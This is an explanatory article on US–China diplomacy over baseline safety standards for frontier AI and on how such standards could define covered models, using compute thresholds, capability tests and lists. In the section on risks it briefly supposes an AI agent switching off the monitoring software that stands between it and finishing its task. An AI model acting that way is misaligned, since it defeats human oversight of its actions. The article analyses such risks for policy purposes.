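# Bilateral agreements on baseline safety standards for frontier AI models

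## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

The United States and China have no bilateral agreement on baseline safety standards for frontier AI, which would commit both governments to hold the companies that build the most capable models to the same minimum duties. Most proposals for such an agreement concern these two countries. They came closest in words on 19 November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," Trump told NBC, adding that the two leaders "didn't get into the definition". The quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregated news report whose conversions into yen suggest a Japanese original, so the English may be a translation back from Japanese. Even so, it is clear enough that Trump described a shared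 opinion that some minimum would be good, rather than the agreement in the report's headline.

A baseline safety standard is a minimum duty that every covered developer must meet, stated precisely enough that an outsider could recognise a breach. The looser term "guardrails" could mean a test before a model's release, a ban on certain military uses, or merely a promise to keep talking. Since 2024, the two governments have agreed in writing on a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and a plan for a channel through which each could contact the other about AI incidents. These promises carry political weight but create no duty under international law.

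### Frontier models and the risks in the talks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The same model can write software, answer questions about virology and operate a computer for its user. These abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data rather than being programmed one by one, and the developer often discovers them only by testing the model. Dangerous new abilities are therefore likely to appear first in frontier models, which is the main reason for writing rules about a handful of models rather than about AI in general.

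Four dangers recur in what officials and policy advisers have said about the talks:

- Misuse by non-state actors, meaning people or groups outside any government. A fraud ring might use a model to impersonate the relatives of thousands of victims at once, work that used to need a large staff.
- Cyberattack, by a state or by anyone else. A model could find an unknown flaw in a power company's software and write the code that exploits it.
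- Biological weapons. Here the worry is expertise: someone with modest training might get from a model the patient troubleshooting that otherwise only an experienced laboratory scientist could give.
- Loss of human control, where nobody need intend any harm. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) might switch off the monitoring software that stands between it and the end of its assigned job.

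Xiao Qian, deputy head of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned in May 2026 that either of the two nuclear-armed rivals could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The specialist newsletter AI Safety in China summarised her argument and those of other Chinese scholars in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government, though the newsletter's editors think that such views help shape the domestic debate.

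The United States and China are the usual parties to bilateral agreements on frontier AI safety because they lead in building the models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called them "the two A.I. superpowers" in remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but said the Chinese were "substantially behind us". If only one country restrained its developers, models from the other would still reach criminals and terrorists everywhere, and the restrained country would suspect it was falling behind for no benefit. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, argues that only these two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring other states towards an effective framework.

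Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is not comfortable with that. She argued in the same month that a few technologically advanced states should not govern AI exclusively among themselves, and that the countries of the Global South need a place in its governance. Her argument is more about how far a two-party deal would reach and whether other countries would accept it than about whether the two should talk. She wants them to exchange methods for evaluating models and reports of safety incidents.

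### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a multilateral text from a summit in Britain, which acknowledged that advanced AI could do serious harm and that countries should cooperate to reduce it (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). A separate bilateral track grew out of a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden that November. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue when Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, visited China in late April 2024, according to Trivium China's *Talking about talking about AI safety* (2024).

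American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In a preview for *The Washington Post*, Eva Dou described the meeting as the first high-level talks between the two countries on the risks of AI, meant to prevent disastrous accidents and unintended war. The American goal was modest. "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here," a senior official told reporters beforehand. That was a reasonable place to start, since two governments cannot set a minimum level of safety until they agree on what safety means.

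The delegations issued no joint text in Geneva. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat now at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in 2026 that past efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or been derailed by unrelated issues. He was describing a longer series of meetings, but his description fits the Geneva talks well.

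The only substantive result of 2024 came on 16 November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva round with producing this understanding. That is plausible because the Geneva round came first, but six months and much other diplomacy separated the two events.

The statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than Siddiqui and colleagues' description of it as an agreement to limit the integration of AI into the weapons' control systems. An AI system could still sort radar data, rank possible threats or draft options for a commander, as long as a human made the decision. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, considers the understanding a real but unfinished consensus between the two countries. He thinks a total ban on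 AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, so he wants the two governments to work out "red lines" that both can accept and detailed procedures for assessing risk. He would also extend the principle to Britain, France and Russia.

The nuclear statement restricts one use of AI by the two countries' armed forces. It also does not cover how companies build, test or release frontier models. The agreement shows that Washington and Beijing can settle on a short text about AI when the danger is extreme, the principle is simple and neither has to change what its companies do.

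In autumn 2024, AI Safety in China reported that both governments had indicated a second round of talks was likely, following a trip to China by the US national security adviser. That round did not take place, and by the time Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, the two sides had not formally discussed the risks of AI for two years.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's visit of 13–15 May 2026 ended that freeze, at least formally. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue. The announcement did not cover which risks the dialogue would address or who would take part.

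American officials said more, but their descriptions did not quite match. Bessent listed upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and elsewhere he mentioned a protocol on "best practices". Trump was vaguer. According to *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, he told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," and did not identify any model, test or duty.

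Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had described the goal differently again. He wanted a "race to the top" on safety, in which both countries would "check brakes before setting off". The difference between this and Bessent's account affects what a baseline could contain. Keeping models away from criminals and terrorists is mostly a matter of security and access, meaning who can obtain a model and what it will do for them. Xie's wording implies examining the model itself before anyone uses it, including for faults that can occur without a malicious user. A dialogue could cover both, but in May neither government had published a text that committed it to either.

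The leaders signed nothing on AI in Beijing. The Next Web noted at the time that "the signed text everyone was watching for did not arrive", and Stan (2026) repeated the point four months later in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity" in which both claimed to have agreed on strategic stability between the two countries but meant different things by it. The AI dialogue seems similarly ambiguous, since each side could announce it at home without having settled what it was for.

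Chinese specialists had narrow and fairly concrete expectations. Xiao thought a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and instead proposed technical exchanges on evaluating model safety, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency, a common terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai's condition for any such work was that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules for assessing risk or reviewing technology that the United States had defined alone.

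The talks then took longer to start than the four to eight weeks Bessent had expected, a timetable that Chinese officials never confirmed. In July Asia Times reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington in September. Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. As late as 3 September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it strange that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

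### The Washington summit of September 2026

On the morning of his talks with Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the statement and cites Bloomberg's report that he expected no moves on guardrails at the summit. His claim about China's position is hard to accept as it stands, because Xi, speaking at the White House that day, urged safeguards that would keep AI "under human control", as the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) puts it.

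Two days later both governments had published lists of outcomes, so for the first time since 2024 official texts from the two sides could be compared. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The South Korean news agency Yonhap quoted its AI passage in full in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), published in The Korea Times. The Chinese list, issued through the state news agency Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has eight points, and AI is the seventh.

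The passages on AI in the two September texts match almost sentence for sentence. Both include a dialogue in which the governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits", a date for the next exchange, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The close match suggests that officials had negotiated the wording, which could not be inferred from the separate announcements in May. The shared wording on the wider relationship also suggests negotiation. Both September texts base the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", whereas the White House's May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), included only fairness and reciprocity.

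The remaining differences are small, but some matter. The next exchange "will occur by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Both texts call it the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one that neither passage identifies. The most likely candidates are the summit and the meetings of the weekend before. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel at those weekend meetings.

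The most visible difference is the name. The White House fact sheet lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese list has an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Trump prefers the new term because, he says, "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not support this. According to the summary in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), Beijing's foreign ministry "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, which stops short of adopting it.

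For now the disagreement is only about vocabulary, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology that everyone else calls AI. It could become a practical problem later, because in ordinary technical usage superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If a future official read the American text in that sense, "SI incidents" would cover far fewer events than "AI incidents", and the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether one had been obliged to call the other. Neither passage contains a joint definition, which would remove the ambiguity.

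Chinese officials also made statements that go beyond the list. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of the technology, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This is closer to Bessent's concern in May than anything in the Chinese announcement that month, but it is Wang's account, and the seventh point contains no commitment to prevent anything.

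Outside its eight points, the Chinese list also records that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The text does not link the memorandum to AI, but it would matter if a malfunctioning military system ever produced the kind of misreading that Xiao described. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

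The September texts contain little that would serve as a safety baseline. They define no class of models and require nothing of any developer. The channel is the most practical item, but the texts do not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments could later negotiate these points through the standing dialogue and the channel, and they now had an official forum for working on two of the four items on Xiao's list from May (common terminology and communication about incidents).

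### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit hosted by China. Their public positions on AI were far apart. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump described regulation as a threat to innovation, whereas Xi wanted humans to stay in control of AI. Trump made his remark to NBC about minimum guardrails the same day. Because the remark is his description of a conversation, it is weaker evidence of what the two governments accept than the September texts, although minimum guardrails are closer to a safety standard than anything in those texts.

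The other claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent and concerns military decisions. On 20 November, after returning from the trip, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a role for humans whenever armed forces use AI. Reuters reported the interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's wording varied. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

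A requirement for human involvement in any military decision would apply even to a single drone choosing a target. A requirement limited to major operations would not, and it would need a definition of "major", which Bessent did not offer. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the 2024 nuclear statement, because an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is still involved. Under any of these readings, the understanding would extend well beyond nuclear weapons and would be the broadest the two leaders have reached on AI in war.

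The evidence that they agreed is one-sided, since Reuters quoted no Chinese official in support of Bessent's account. Xi's public call for human control is consistent with that account but does not by itself confirm a new commitment. He had made much the same call in Washington two months earlier, when neither government reported any understanding on military decisions. Until a Chinese official text contains the commitment, it is most accurately described as a claim by an American cabinet member.

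It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. Yonhap interpreted the "next exchange" mentioned in September as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the exchange was the conversation Trump described to NBC, and the two governments held it on schedule. The texts may instead have meant a working session of officials, but the Reuters report of 21 November on what Bessent considered the trip's achievements does not mention one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

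## Which models and which duties a baseline covers

When Trump and Xi left "minimum guardrails" undefined in Shenzhen, they left open almost everything that would let an outsider recognise a breach. A baseline safety standard needs five parts. Suppose the two governments wanted developers to check new models for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Their text would have to settle:

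- the models covered, such as every model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros)
- the act required, such as running an agreed set of biology tests before anyone outside the development team uses the model
- the test of whether the developer did it, such as a complete set of results, dated before first use, for the same version of the model that people then used
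- the evidence owed, such as a report to the developer's own government within 30 days, and a short confirmation from that government to the other
- what follows a failure, such as a suspension of the model until the developer has run the tests.

The details are only illustrations, but small changes to them alter the standard a good deal. The example requires a developer to run the tests, but not to act if a model turns out to be very good at biological weapons tasks. A duty to withhold such a model, or to add safeguards before releasing it, needs separate wording.

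The agreement also has to specify the consequences of a failure for both the company and its government, because governments make the promise but companies have to carry it out. If an American developer skipped the tests, the United States would still be in compliance if it suspended the developer's model, but not if it did nothing. Without a clause on failures, the two governments could argue indefinitely about whether one company's lapse was a breach by the state.

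### Principles, best practices and limits on development

Xi's demand that AI stay "under human control" is a principle that could lead to at least three different standards. A developer might have to show that an AI agent stops when an operator orders it to, even halfway through a task. It might have to make the agent ask a person before any irreversible step, such as deleting a database. Or a named executive might have to approve each new model. A company could meet any one of these standards, neglect the other two and sincerely claim to honour the principle.

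A best practice is more concrete, but a developer may depart from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These frameworks can be demanding, but each developer writes its own, so the practice becomes a baseline only when both governments set a minimum that every covered developer must meet.

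A limit on development restricts how much AI research a company does or how quickly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the disclosures, and that companies then shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Audited disclosure could be part of a baseline, but the shift is a limit on development. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that, with a cap of 15% from January 2027, the shift would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also mixed the two kinds of rule. His five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, begin with risk assessment, testing and auditing, and outside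 evaluators who work within the company. They end with a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a general pacing of the frontier.

An agreement could use the same compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, either to require tests for any model above it or to forbid anyone to train such a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies the prohibition and points out that even a ceiling below what developers commonly use would not pause progress, because training data and methods would keep improving. Finke's main subject is the problem of when to lift such a ceiling. A duty to test doesn't raise that problem, although it does need revision.

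The distinction matters because Trump, who is wary of regulation, might accept a duty to test more readily than a ceiling. But the difference is partly one of degree, because a strict enough test will also slow development if a developer must hold a model back until it passes.

### The summit phrases against the five parts

The table sets out what the leaders and their officials have supplied so far.

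| Phrase | Models covered | Act required | Test of whether it was done | Evidence owed | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Biden and Xi, 2024) | Any AI used in that decision | Leave the decision to humans | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| "Exchange views on risks and benefits" (both texts, September 2026) | No particular models | Hold a meeting | Whether officials met by the stated date | Missing | Missing |
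| "A bilateral communication channel" for incidents (both texts, September 2026) | No particular models | Set up the channel | Whether the channel exists | Missing | Missing |
| Prevent "misuse and abuse" (Wang Yi, September 2026) | All AI, by implication | Prevent it, by unstated means | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| AI "under human control" (Xi, September 2026) | All AI, by implication | Keep control, by unstated means | Missing | Missing | Missing |
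| "Minimum guardrails" (Trump, November 2026) | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| No "major military operation" without a human involved (Bessent's account, November 2026) | AI in the armed forces | Involve a human | Missing, as "major" and "involved" have no definition | Missing | Missing |

The dialogue and the channel come closest to usable duties, since anyone can find out whether officials met. But these duties fall on governments, not developers, and setting up a channel does not oblige anyone to use it.

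The last two columns, evidence and consequences, are empty in every row. They are also harder to agree on, because evidence means opening company records and a consequence means that a government acts against one of its own leading firms. Neither side has necessarily refused these parts, since the talks had barely begun and leaders seldom negotiate such details in person.

### Estimating training compute

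Of the five parts, coverage looks the most technical and is perhaps the easiest to get wrong. The usual starting point is a compute threshold, a rule that covers a model if its training used more than a set number of operations. For the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, engineers estimate that number as

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is 6. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these N is the active number.

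A model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text takes an estimated 6 × (2×10^11) × (3×10^13), or 3.6×10^25, operations to train. That is above the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and below the threshold of 10^26 in California's law on frontier models. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover this model if it used the EU threshold, but not if it used California's.

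The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If the example model generated 10 trillion tokens of practice attempts and learned from all of them, generating them would take about 4×10^24 operations and learning from them another 1.2×10^25, raising the total to 5.2×10^25. Unless the agreement specified whether to count this phase, two honest developers could report figures more than 40% apart for identical models.

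Compute still has an advantage over other measures because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it as a stand-in for risk partly because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to support a better criterion. They describe the size of a training run as only "sometimes" a proxy for risk.

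### Why a fixed line ages

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure accompanied an essay by its chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a pseudonymous forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. An agreement that relied only on California's 10^26 threshold would therefore have missed most of the models a leading developer released that year.

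Better training methods explain much of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach a given level of ability with about one-sixth of the compute needed a year earlier. At that rate, if a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, reaching it takes about 10^26 / 6^t operations after t years, or 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two. The compute needed falls below the European threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months, so making a threshold ten times stricter keeps models with that ability covered for only a little more than a year longer.

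The sixfold figure is an estimate of general progress, and the computing power needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall more slowly. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the new methods of 2026 were worth about a factor of three. At threefold a year, the same ability would take 25 months to fall below 10^25, so the threshold would still become outdated, but more slowly. Kaplan expects the problem to grow. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments and for producing training data, but a threshold on a single run does not count those.

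Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would cover far more than frontier models. When Anthropic's draft bill with that threshold circulated in Congress in October, he wrote that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later said that the costs would burden smaller developers and could favour the richest laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

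That comparison is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure for most Claude models, but it could still be right for the largest ones. The disclosure applies only to "most" models, and Nesov reads it as consistent with Anthropic's biggest models having used more than 10^26. Sacks's worry about small firms does not depend on the exact figure, since ordinary companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

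The dispute over where to set the threshold reflects two different purposes. If a baseline is meant to stop a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold has to fall each year, because the danger does not shrink when stronger models appear elsewhere. If the baseline is meant for abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold can rise with the frontier, and a handful of companies will always be above it. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, so Washington and Beijing would have to choose one purpose or set two thresholds.

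### Capability thresholds, developer size and lists

A capability threshold applies once a model can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. In the Frontier Model Forum's example for a biological attack, novices work through a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without it, and assessors compare their success rates. Such a threshold is based directly on the danger and does not become outdated as training methods improve.

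The weakness of a capability threshold is that somebody has to test a model to learn whether the rule applies. A duty to test cannot cover only the models that have already shown the dangerous ability, so the agreement still needs a compute threshold, which is easier to check, to trigger the first round of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, also conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

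Governments could decide which models a baseline covers partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A developer can obtain this figure early and without dangerous experiments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, though he was concerned with the pace of development. Data that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's essay suggest that governments should not use loss alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4.5 only 137. The reversal came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture. A threshold between those losses would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted o3, the more capable model.

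Legislators can also define a dangerous model by the harm it could cause. Anthropic's October draft would have let the US government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Their objection is sound, and it applies with more force between rival governments, because deciding whether a risk is "foreseeable" and "imminent" requires a prediction, and two governments that distrust each other will seldom make the same one.

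Size rules cover the developer instead of the model. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes a California bill of December 2026 that applies to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Together, the two conditions resolve most of Sacks's objection, because few start-ups that cross the compute line will have spent a billion dollars. But a spending test would be awkward between the United States and China, because salaries and chip prices differ and a company can move costs to an affiliate.

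The two governments could also keep a joint list of named models, revised at intervals, instead of using a formula. Finke notes, about the conditions for lifting a limit, that accuracy generally trades off against verifiability, and a list is an extreme case. Both sides can easily check whether a model is on it, but it goes out of date between revisions. Anthropic alone introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September, so a list revised every January would have missed all four for months. If each addition needed both signatures, either government could also shield its own developers by refusing to sign. It would help if models above some compute line joined the list automatically and came off only when both sides agreed.

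### Three hard cases

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, makes a simple compute threshold unreliable. Suppose a student model with 20 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens, many of them written by the large model in the earlier example. Its own training takes 6×10^23 operations, about one-seventeenth of the European threshold. Counting the teacher's compute as well would bring the total to nearly 3.7×10^25, but the same rule would cover a customer-service model that had copied only a polite tone. A developer that collected the outputs through a public service may not know how much compute the teacher used. Outsiders know even less, and Nesov could only guess that Claude Opus 4.8 had learned partly from Anthropic's larger Mythos 5.

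A rule based on company size covers a distilled model if a large company trained it, but not if a start-up did. A joint list covers the model only after officials have noticed it. A capability threshold classifies it correctly, provided that something prompts a test. The most practical way to prompt one may be to require developers to declare any substantial distillation from a covered model, though a developer that copied a rival's model without permission would have a strong reason not to declare it.

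For models used only inside a company, the problem is less the coverage rule than when the duty begins, because a duty that starts at release never applies to them. The strongest models may be of this kind. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model of November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best it had released. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses an earlier unreleased system, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

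Compute and capability thresholds can cover these models if the duty begins when training ends or when staff start to use the model. A list can cover them only if developers must tell their governments what they have built. Rules based on company size work best here because they apply to a company whose existence is public. The evidence could then cover the company as a whole. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

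Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, make it unclear who owes the duty. Suppose someone downloads the 3.6×10^25 model and trains it for another 10^22 operations to answer requests it used to refuse. The rule covers the altered version only if it counts the original training as well as the new. The person responsible may be a student using a rented computer who doesn't know the agreement exists. A size rule would exempt that student, and a joint list would be hard to keep current with thousands of renamed copies in circulation.

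Once a model's weights are public, a government can fine the developer or order websites to delete their copies, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The duty therefore has to fall on the original developer before release. The capability threshold also has to apply to what the model can do after someone has tried to strip out its safeguards. This is stricter than testing the model as shipped, and developers that release open weights would bear most of the extra cost.

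## What American and Chinese rules already have in common

An agreement can most easily include duties that both countries already impose, or that developers in both already practise, because neither government has to give up much. By December 2026 both countries had rules for powerful AI models, but had written them for different reasons. A Chinese company must register a chatbot and get it through a security assessment before the public can use it, though the assessment mostly covers the content of the chatbot's answers. American evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, but usually only if the developer agrees.

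### Federal testing in the United States

The closest thing to a national American rule is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

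This executive order instructs federal agencies and places no duty on developers. It expressly rules out interpreting these steps as authority for compulsory licensing. It is also narrow, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

Much of the rest is secret. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of the tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Developers at a White House meeting that week accepted the framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders don't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. In October it was still unclear whether the framework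 prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, the framework would have to change before Chinese and American officials could jointly test an American model.

The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps amount to licensing. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but OpenAI confirmed the request, and the action against Anthropic relied on an existing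 legal power. Washington could probably stop a dangerous release if it had promised Beijing to do so, but Chinese officials would still not know what tests an American model has to pass.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests for a wider range of dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions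 with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block.

In September 2026 Trump also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

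### State laws in California and New York

The clearest legal duties on American frontier developers come from two states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer assesses dangerous abilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, and what precautions apply once a model crosses a threshold. It must also explain how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to the state within 24 hours.

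New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese regulation with foreign rules, describes the act's text as nearly identical to that of California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines for repeat offences can reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

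Both laws let developers choose their own thresholds. A company has to follow its framework, but it can also rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably question how much a duty to follow such a framework guarantees from one year to the next.

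State law also complicates an agreement between national governments. Trump cannot promise that California will keep SB 53, and the incident reports it requires go to the state government rather than the federal government. Congress could replace the state laws with a national one, but an executive order generally could not. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

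### Registration, standards and guidance in China

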